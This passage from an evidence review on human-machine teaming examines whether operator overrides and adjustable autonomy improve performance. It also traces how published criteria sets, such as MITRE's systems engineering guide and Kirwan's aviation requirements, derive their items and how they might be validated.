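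The drones mislabelled two targets in each mission and missed two more. Participants left more wrong labels uncorrected as autonomy rose. Under veto, they left the most uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets the drones had missed. Rebensky and colleagues therefore favour consent, which brought nearly all the reduction in workload and left fewer errors on the map.

They also cite the route choices in support of the middle levels, but this evidence is weak because even the largest difference, four wrong routes against none, would arise by chance about one time in eight. The measure of trust is also weak. Researchers counted the pictures participants took themselves as a sign of distrust, but participants also had to take pictures to find targets the drones had missed.

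### Whether an available override works

Participants in Rebensky's veto condition could correct any label at any time, and the researchers had told them that the drones made mistakes about one time in ten. By themselves, the drones would have labelled 22 of 26 targets correctly, or 85%. If the published scores count all 26 targets, participants with the veto raised this to 88.5%, a net gain of about one target out of a possible four.

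The condition was also less of a veto than its name suggests, because the drones filed each label before informing the participant. This does little harm on a map, where someone can correct the label a minute later, but a correction would be useless if the machine had already fired a missile.

An override prevents harm only if the person notices the error, judges it correctly and acts before it is too late:

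chance that the override works = chance of noticing × chance of judging correctly × chance of acting in time

Each probability in this formula assumes that the previous step succeeded. If the probabilities are 70%, 80% and 90%, the override works only about half the time, although every step looks fairly dependable. A larger stop button improves only the last step, and the first step is often the weakest.

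The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that drivers who did other things while the car drove itself were less aware than people driving by hand. High automation makes it easier to do other things because the driver no longer has to attend to the road as a driver with cruise control does. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the evidence on partial automation as mixed, so drivers may lose attention but will not necessarily do so.

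A second machine can help people notice the first one's errors, but people may come to depend on the second machine too. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports an experiment in simulated air traffic control. One aid highlighted aircraft that might come into conflict, and a more automated aid did more of the controller's job. Reliable highlighting helped participants detect failures of the more automated aid. But when both aids failed, the share of participants who missed the failure was 15 percentage points higher than when the more automated aid failed without highlighting. Participants seem to have looked mainly where the highlighting directed them. A warning system therefore makes an override more dependable only if it doesn't tend to fail at the same time as the machine it monitors.

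Overrides probably work less well in everyday use than in experiments. Rebensky's drones made four errors in five minutes, whereas a mature system may go months without a serious one. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, so a session with several failures partly measures how well they respond once they are on guard. The failures in experiments are also unrealistically alike. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed driving experiments in 2024 and found that many staged similar takeovers, and only two used failures that arose from the wider system, such as a sensor feeding false data to software that otherwise works.

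### Fixed against adjustable control

If high automation suits routine work and low automation keeps people ready for failures, switching between them might give some of each benefit. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of automation that changed during the task, whether the person or the machine made the change. Performance was better than in the comparison conditions (g of about 0.35, interval 0.10 to 0.60), as was the handling of errors and failures (about 0.30, 0.05 to 0.55). Workload was lower (about 0.50, 0.25 to 0.75).

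These averages are of limited use because they mix comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with no automation. People who get help with a hard task may do better than people who get none, even if the help never changes. Johnson also gives only approximate figures. One of the included studies, by de Visser and Parasuraman, separated the two comparisons and found that people working with robots reported less workload with adaptive help than with fixed help or none.

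The trigger for a change in autonomy seems to matter. According to Johnson, systems that responded to the operator's state, such as high workload, brought the largest gains, while those that responded to poor performance brought the smallest and least consistent. In experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues, performance triggers sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. Operators may feel reprimanded when a machine steps in after a mistake. Under high stress, people who controlled the changes themselves used more active strategies and felt more confident than people whose machine made the changes. In a low-stress setting, no arrangement clearly improved performance on the main task.

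Recent comparisons have focused on how people experience the work. Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann (2024) compared adaptable with fixed automation in two online studies of air traffic control, focusing on people's sense of autonomy and competence. Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) earlier reported from Rieth's research that adaptable automation did not worsen performance or workload. This suggests that controllers can keep some choice without performing worse, but it does not show that they perform better.

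Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025) compared fixed, adaptable and adaptive control in a laboratory where people assembled gearboxes with a robot. Changeable control seemed to improve the workers' experience, but neither adaptable nor adaptive control was consistently better than the other. The sample was small, so the study may have missed real differences. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (2026) describes a design with three modes: the program only informs the controller, recommends an action and waits for confirmation, or acts and notifies the controller, who can veto. In workshops, expert controllers helped define limits on what the program may do and when it may switch modes. Their views are useful for design, but the workshops did not test whether controllers intervene in time.

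The recommendation to adjust autonomy is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. Kargarnovin and colleagues conclude that teams work best when people can adjust autonomy and delegation as the task progresses, although few of the studies in their review focused on autonomy. A stronger experiment would give two groups the same total amount of automation, switched on at busy moments for one group and at random moments for the other. If the first group did better, the timing would explain the gain.

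### Grades for control

Engineers can easily add a stop button or a choice of modes, so whether a design achieves adjustable autonomy depends on whether control reaches the right partner in time to be useful.

| Quality | Production link | Performance link |
|---|---|---|
| Directability | Thin | Thin |
| Adjustable autonomy | Conditional | Thin |

In the few experiments on directability that measured corrections, people with full authority to intervene still left errors in place. Asking for consent before the machine acts appears to work better than allowing corrections afterwards, but only one experiment compared the two directly, and most of its participants were inexperienced. None of these experiments compared a machine that people could redirect with an otherwise identical one that they could not, so the size of the benefit of directability is unknown. An override may still be worth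 having for the rare case in which it prevents a disaster.

Adjustable autonomy gets a higher grade for production because adaptive systems lowered workload in nearly all the studies that measured it. The exceptions were mainly systems that changed the level of automation in response to poor performance. The performance grade remains "thin" despite the number of studies because the pooled results don't separate the benefit of adjusting automation from the benefit of having it at all.

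## Where published criteria sets come from

Several published criteria sets include a requirement that operators be able to override the machine, alongside requirements on trust, transparency and shared awareness. These sets turn research into requirements that engineers can build to and testers can check. But a requirement can be sensible and have a citation even if no one has tested whether teams that meet it perform better. To judge a criteria set, readers need to know how its authors chose the items and whether meeting them predicts joint performance.

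### MITRE's ten themes

MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, surveyed the literature for engineers who build military systems. The resulting *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) contains well over 100 requirements in ten themes. It describes them as "evidence-based requirements" for machines ranging from autonomous vehicles to assistants that help people reason.

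| Theme | What the machine or its designers should do |
|---|---|
| Observability | Show what the machine is doing and how the task is progressing |
| Predictability | Make the machine's intentions and future actions understandable |
| Directing attention | Point people to important changes, warnings and obstacles |
| Exploring the solution space | Offer several distinct plans and ways to compare them |
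| Adaptability | Recognise unexpected situations and change course |
| Directability | Let people redirect, stop or override the machine |
| Calibrated trust | Help people judge when and how much to trust the machine |
| Common ground | Keep goals, beliefs and assumptions shared among members |
| Information presentation | Make information simple and easy to understand |
| Design process | Study users' work and check designs in realistic scenarios |

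In a companion paper, *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, McDermott, Walker and colleagues (2017) describe sorting through 76 papers for those most likely to contain guidance they could cite. They summarised 39 of these, grouped the advice into themes and rewrote it as requirements. They drew the themes from their reading rather than fixing them in advance.

Although this is a good way to collect advice, it weighs evidence poorly. The companion paper describes no step in which the team graded papers by their methods or compared studies that disagreed. A search for guidance also favours papers that give recommendations, so it could easily miss an experiment that found no benefit from a display.

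McDermott and colleagues do not expect any one system to meet every requirement, and they warn that some requirements contradict others. Engineers are meant to select the relevant ones and adapt them after interviewing at least three to five experts in each role, such as pilot or mission manager. Expert judgement therefore shapes the list through both the papers it cites and the people who tailor it. Because the list is tailored to each project, a trial could test a single requirement or one project's list, but nobody can validate the guide as a whole.

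### Three requirements traced to their source

The guide gives numbered sources for most of its requirements. The three requirements traced here come from the observability, calibrated trust and common ground themes, and all cite the same conference paper. At least 14 requirements in six of the guide's ten themes cite that paper. Three requirements are too few to show what proportion of the guide rests on experiments.

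In *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork*, Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014) looked for principles of good teamwork between people and automation in nuclear power plants. They ran no experiment, but reviewed research on human teams, then research on teams that include automation, and compared the two.

| Requirement in the guide | Matching passage in the cited paper | Type of source |
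|---|---|---|
| Observability: tell people when the level of automation changes | A principle taken from a 2010 review | Expert judgement based on a review |
| Calibrated trust: show when people can rely on the machine, when they should watch it more closely and when its performance is unacceptable | Another principle from the same review | Expert judgement based on a review |
| Common ground: let people and machines back each other up without being asked | A description of successful crews made up only of people | Expert judgement, extended from human teams |

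The first two requirements closely follow a table that Joe and colleagues took from a 2010 report by John O'Hara and James Higgins. O'Hara and Higgins had derived the table's principles from a review of earlier studies, some of which may well be experiments. To see those studies, an engineer would have to go from the guide to the conference paper, then to the 2010 report, and then to the studies.

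Joe and colleagues thought the principles relied on too simple a picture of teamwork, and said the next phase of their research would be to define reasonable requirements. Four years later, the MITRE guide presented the same principles as things a machine "shall" do.

The common-ground requirement has weaker support. Joe and colleagues report that successful nuclear crews monitor one another, back each other up, look for errors and question improper procedures. They cite a 2005 book chapter for this, and the crews were human. A related requirement, that people and machines should be able to critique each other's procedures, matches the rest of the passage and appears twice in the guide. Yet Joe and colleagues conclude that principles of human teamwork "do not translate well to human-automation teams". One limitation they list is that automation may not know when a person needs help, which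 it would have to know to offer backup.

Several sources cited for one requirement may not support it independently. Under the guide's broadest observability requirement, the machine must report its goals, status, actions, progress and difficulties. The guide cites Joe's paper, a 1997 book by the aviation researcher Charles Billings and a 2005 paper by the engineer David Woods for this requirement. Joe and colleagues list Billings's book among the works that used human teamwork as a model for automation, so the first two sources share some reasoning.

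Another requirement, that machines be consistent and effective, cites a meta-analysis of trust in automation by Schaefer and colleagues. Four of the 11 requirements under calibrated trust have no citation, including the one that the machine should reveal the assumptions behind its calculations.

A requirement drawn from theory can still be right. The guide says machines should show their projections and how uncertain those projections are. It cites the transparency model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014, before anyone had tested it on drone operators. By 2018, Mercado's experiment had found that students chose plans more accurately when the display included this information. The guide could therefore have cited an experiment, but it cites only the model. Tracing a citation shows what an author relied on, but the requirement has to be judged on all the evidence.

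It is fair to call the guide "evidence-based" if evidence includes reviews and expert advice, but a programme manager would be wrong to think the term means that someone had tested each requirement.

### How other authors chose their items

One of the guide's main sources is *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, a theoretical essay published in 2004 by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues. At least eight requirements cite it, including that machines should behave predictably and that people and machines should be able to negotiate goals. Klein and his colleagues called these items challenges because designers had yet to solve them. Rewriting them as requirements adds no evidence that meeting them improves performance.

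In coactive design, developed by the robotics researcher Matthew Johnson and colleagues, engineers design a machine's autonomy around the ways people and the machine depend on each other. They check whether each partner can observe, predict and direct the other. Johnson's group illustrated its ideas with examples from the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US military competition for disaster-response robots. Building a robot for a competition can expose problems that a theorist would miss, but the entries differ in too many ways to show what any one principle contributed. None of the 17 experiments reviewed in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* used the coactive design model, but the review covered only transparency, so it could have missed experiments on directing a machine.

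Berretta and colleagues' definition of human-AI teaming calls shared situational awareness and shared mental models "necessary", along with trust. To develop it, they grouped papers published since 2021 by the sources they cited in common, which produced five clusters, and read the best-connected tenth of each. None of these papers gave a definition they thought adequate, so they wrote their own by combining what they had read with theories of human teams, especially a list of teamwork skills by the psychologist Janis Cannon-Bowers and colleagues.

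The review provides little support for the word "necessary". Four papers named trust as something that teaming depends on, two named shared mental models and one named situational awareness. Berretta and colleagues counted a quality if a paper described it this way, for instance by stating that a successful team needs it, so the counts include other researchers' opinions as well as their results. A definition may still require these qualities by choice, but that requirement is not evidence that teams fail without them.

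#### Metrics for testers

Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) set stricter rules in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*. They considered 188 articles and looked for metrics covered in at least 15 peer-reviewed publications, evaluated more than once, and measurable objectively without invasive methods. Each metric also had to suit every application they considered, from bomb disposal to healthcare.

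These rules led them to leave out trust, which they considered important, because they found no concrete, objective way to measure it and no strong correlation between such measurements and team performance. They excluded cognitive load and fatigue for the same reasons. Because the rules are explicit, it is easier to see that their choice of "mental computation" was inconsistent. Their version of that category includes cognitive load, and studies had not found a consistent correlation between patterns of cognitive load and efficiency.

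One of their chosen metrics, robot attention demand, is the share of time that a robot takes from its operator:

attention demand = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect tolerance)

Interaction effort is the time the operator spends on the robot, and neglect tolerance is how long the robot can then work acceptably alone. If instructing a robot takes 20 seconds and it then works well for 60, its attention demand is 20/80, or 25%. One operator could in principle handle four such robots. Studies of robots and software agents had linked lower attention demand to better performance, but Damacharla and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had evaluated the metric with human-machine teams. It still met their selection rules, which were based on the number of publications and evaluations and didn't require any of them to involve such a team.

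The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, prepared another set for the Pentagon's testing office. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) sort their metrics into capability (what the team can do), interaction (how its members work together) and performance (what they achieve). They want testers to measure all three, because a team may succeed in a test despite a weakness that would cause failure elsewhere. In their example, a drone finds survivors in a collapsed building, a robot pulls them out and a medic treats them. A test with only two survivors may not reveal that the robot ignores the drone's messages while busy.

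Wojton and colleagues state that all their metrics come from earlier scientific research. Some of that research consists of other criteria sets, such as Damacharla's review, which they cite for both compatible knowledge and clear roles. They also say that the framework lets testers judge whether a team is effective in general, not only on the task they watched. That would require evidence that interaction scores on one task predict performance on another. Such evidence was unlikely to exist for military teams, because Wojton and colleagues describe human-machine teams as never having undergone test and evaluation.

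#### A current set for aviation

Newer sets are more detailed. Kirwan's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) contains 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to whether an organisation is ready to use the system. In an earlier paper, Kirwan and colleagues wrote that design requirements for human-AI teaming come from existing knowledge and guidance in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment.

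Design teams have applied the 165 requirements to three prototypes, two for cockpits and one for an air traffic control tower. Kirwan reports that the set seems to suit designs at different stages and machines with different degrees of autonomy, and that the teams found the approach acceptable. These results are useful because engineers will ignore a list they find unworkable. The results do not show whether pilots or controllers performed better with a prototype that met more of the requirements.

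| Criteria set | Main basis for the items | Practical use or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Klein's challenges (2004) | Theory | Later guides adopted many of them |
| Coactive design | Theory and engineering experience | Examples from a robotics competition |
| MITRE guide (2018) | Advice in published papers | A pilot evaluation of one prototype |
| Damacharla's metrics (2018) | Published studies, filtered by explicit rules | Separate studies of individual metrics |
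| Defense Analyses framework (2021) | Published research and other criteria sets | Proposed for military testers |
| Berretta's definition (2023) | Theory of human teams and a literature review | Proposed for researchers |
| Kirwan's requirements (2025) | Human factors knowledge and guidance | Applied to three prototypes |

We found no study that scored human-machine teams against any of these seven sets and then tested whether higher-scoring teams performed better.

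### The argument from human teams

Many of the items depend on an argument that their authors seldom spell out:

1. Human teams need a certain quality, such as trust or backup.
2. A machine can be a member of a team.
3. Human-machine teams therefore need that quality too.

*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) describes modeling human-machine teams on human teams as the field's prevailing assumption. The assumption also affects how researchers measure teamwork. The National Academies report that researchers have adapted measures of communication, coordination and team trust from all-human teams.

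The evidence for the first premise varies by quality, and "need" is usually too strong a word. For instance, shared mental models correlate only moderately with performance in human teams, so many teams with below-average shared models still do well. The sources vary too. Joe and colleagues drew their principles of human teamwork mainly from research on teams and nuclear crews, but they also cite *The Five Dysfunctions of a Team*, a popular business book.

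Whether a machine can be a team member depends on the definition. Wojton and colleagues consider a machine a teammate if it pursues the same goal as the people, affects the situation and coordinates its actions with theirs. Many machines can meet all three conditions and still lack much of what makes a human colleague trustworthy. Joe and colleagues point out that automation has no sense of responsibility and does not try harder when someone appeals to team spirit. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* adds that a machine has nothing to lose. A soldier may get hurt if a teammate fails, and this shared vulnerability is part of trust between people.

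People treat machines somewhat like colleagues. In an experiment by Walliser and colleagues, participants worked with either a person or an autonomous system, which they either collaborated with as a teammate or directed as a tool. They sent more messages about the task when collaborating, and about as many to the machine as to the person. But they sent acknowledgements and messages about performance only to people. A criterion based on how human teams discuss the task might therefore apply to a machine teammate, while one that relies on people acknowledging messages might not.

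Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Human crews need sleep, and a machine can join a crew, but the machine still doesn't need sleep. Whether a quality matters for a mixed team depends on why human teams need it and whether that reason applies to each member of the mixed team.

| What human teams need | Why they need it | Whether the reason applies with a machine |
|---|---|---|
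| Timely information | No member sees everything | Yes, in both directions |
| Backup | Members get tired, overloaded or confused | Yes for the people; the machine needs help mainly with situations its designers did not foresee |
| Belief in the team | Committed people make more effort | Only for the people |

A list based only on human teams would also be unlikely to include compatibility between versions of a machine. When a human colleague returns from a training course, teammates can usually assume that they can still do last week's work. But an update can make a machine better overall and worse at tasks it used to do well, as happened to some players in the assembly-line game.

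Research on human teams is still a good source of ideas to test. For example, coordination training also helped drone teams with a simulated machine teammate. Some objections to comparing human-machine teams with human teams have weakened. Joe and colleagues wrote in 2014 that automation communicated only through fixed formats on displays, but language models can now discuss a task in ordinary sentences. Their point about responsibility still stands because it does not depend on how well a machine communicates.

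### Accidents and the cost of waiting

Designers cannot wait for a trial of every requirement, because a military programme has to decide what to build long before anyone can test the finished system with trained crews. Doing nothing is also a decision, and an untested requirement may still be useful.

Accidents also provide evidence. No ethical experiment could recreate the 737 MAX crashes, but investigators could trace the events from a faulty sensor to the loss of the aircraft. Their findings strongly support telling pilots about software that can push the nose down by itself.

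Field observation can uncover problems that laboratory tests miss. The National Academies describe an AI that detected diabetic eye disease about as accurately as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons researchers traced to the clinics' working environment. Joe and colleagues describe crews trying a computerised version of their emergency procedures in a nuclear training simulator. The system reduced the work so much that the supervisor could follow the procedures alone. The other operators then lost track of what was happening and felt unsure what to do, which neither the designers nor the plant's staff had expected.

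Accidents and field reports are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often a quality makes the difference. Suppose investigators find poor communication in 16 of 20 ship collisions. That would be an important clue if poor communication occurred on only one safe voyage in ten, but it would not help identify the cause if poor communication were equally common on safe voyages. Investigators seldom study safe voyages as closely as collisions, so they may not know which is true.

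An accident also doesn't show which remedy will work. Licensed nuclear crews detected fewer deviations in the plant when they received two extra displays of what an automated agent was doing, so the 737 MAX crashes don't establish that every automated system should display its activity in detail. A new cockpit display takes some of the pilot's attention on every flight, whereas mentioning the software in the manual takes little effort and leaves the cockpit unchanged.

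It is therefore reasonable to adopt a requirement without a trial if it is cheap, easy to reverse and comes with a clear explanation of how it prevents harm. A requirement that adds workload, changes who has control or gives people a reason to rely more on the machine needs better evidence because it could make matters worse.

Designers can also collect evidence as they work. In July 2017, evaluators used the MITRE themes to assess a prototype for controlling several unmanned vehicles. They found that when the system started a task by itself, the task appeared on the screen and users had to investigate why. A developer who adds the reason to the display could have a few dozen operators try both versions before choosing one to install. This would take days or weeks and would test the change on the actual system with the people who use it.

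### Three meanings of "validated"

Papers may describe a criteria set as validated when experts agree with it, when its scores are consistent, or when its scores predict performance. For example, a testing office's checklist for rating how well drone-planning programs support calibrated trust could be called validated on any of these grounds.

**Experts agree.** The office could ask experienced operators whether each item is relevant and whether anything is missing. Kirwan reports acceptance from design teams, which is similar evidence. Experts can spot an item that makes no sense in a cockpit, but they may share a mistaken belief about what helps. For example, Chen and colleagues, who were experts on transparency, worried that it would increase workload, but it did not in most later experiments.

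**Scores are consistent.** Two evaluators who rate the same program should give it similar scores, and items meant to measure the same thing should tend to rise and fall together. A common measure of the second kind of consistency, in its standardised form, depends on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

consistency = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A checklist of five items with an average correlation of 0.3 has a consistency of 0.68. With 20 such items, consistency rises to 0.90, although the items are no more closely related. A long checklist can therefore look precise and still measure the wrong thing. If every item is about how much information the program displays, the scores may be highly consistent without measuring whether users can tell good advice from bad.

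To show that scores predict performance, the office would have to rate a number of programs and then check whether operators achieve more with the ones that scored well. With 20 programs, the correlation would have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a small study could easily miss a useful but modest relationship. The test should also use new operators and missions, because if the checklist's items were chosen to fit the results of these same missions, the scores would be bound to match those results.

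The National Academies consider measures of workload and situational awareness well studied and validated for people working with automation. For trust, mental models and the quality of explanations, they found a growing number of competing measures that researchers had yet to show were consistent and valid. Damacharla and colleagues cite tests of human judgement with samples of 1,200 to 10,600 people, and report that most gave accurate results. These large samples support the tests as measures of a person's judgement, but they do not establish that a human-machine team with a higher-scoring member will achieve more.

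A checklist may predict performance without showing what to change. A company with more money might produce both a better display and a more accurate planning program. Its products would score and perform well even if the display contributed nothing. Copying the display would not help a competitor whose program gives bad advice.

An experiment on a single requirement can avoid this problem. To test the MITRE requirement that a machine should tell people when its level of automation changes, researchers could randomly assign trained crews to two versions of the same program, one that announces each change and one that only updates a small indicator on the screen. They would record how often crews failed to notice that a task had become theirs, how quickly they took it over and how many missions succeeded. If evaluators had rated both versions against the full checklist beforehand, the experiment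 would also provide a first test of whether a higher score went with better performance.
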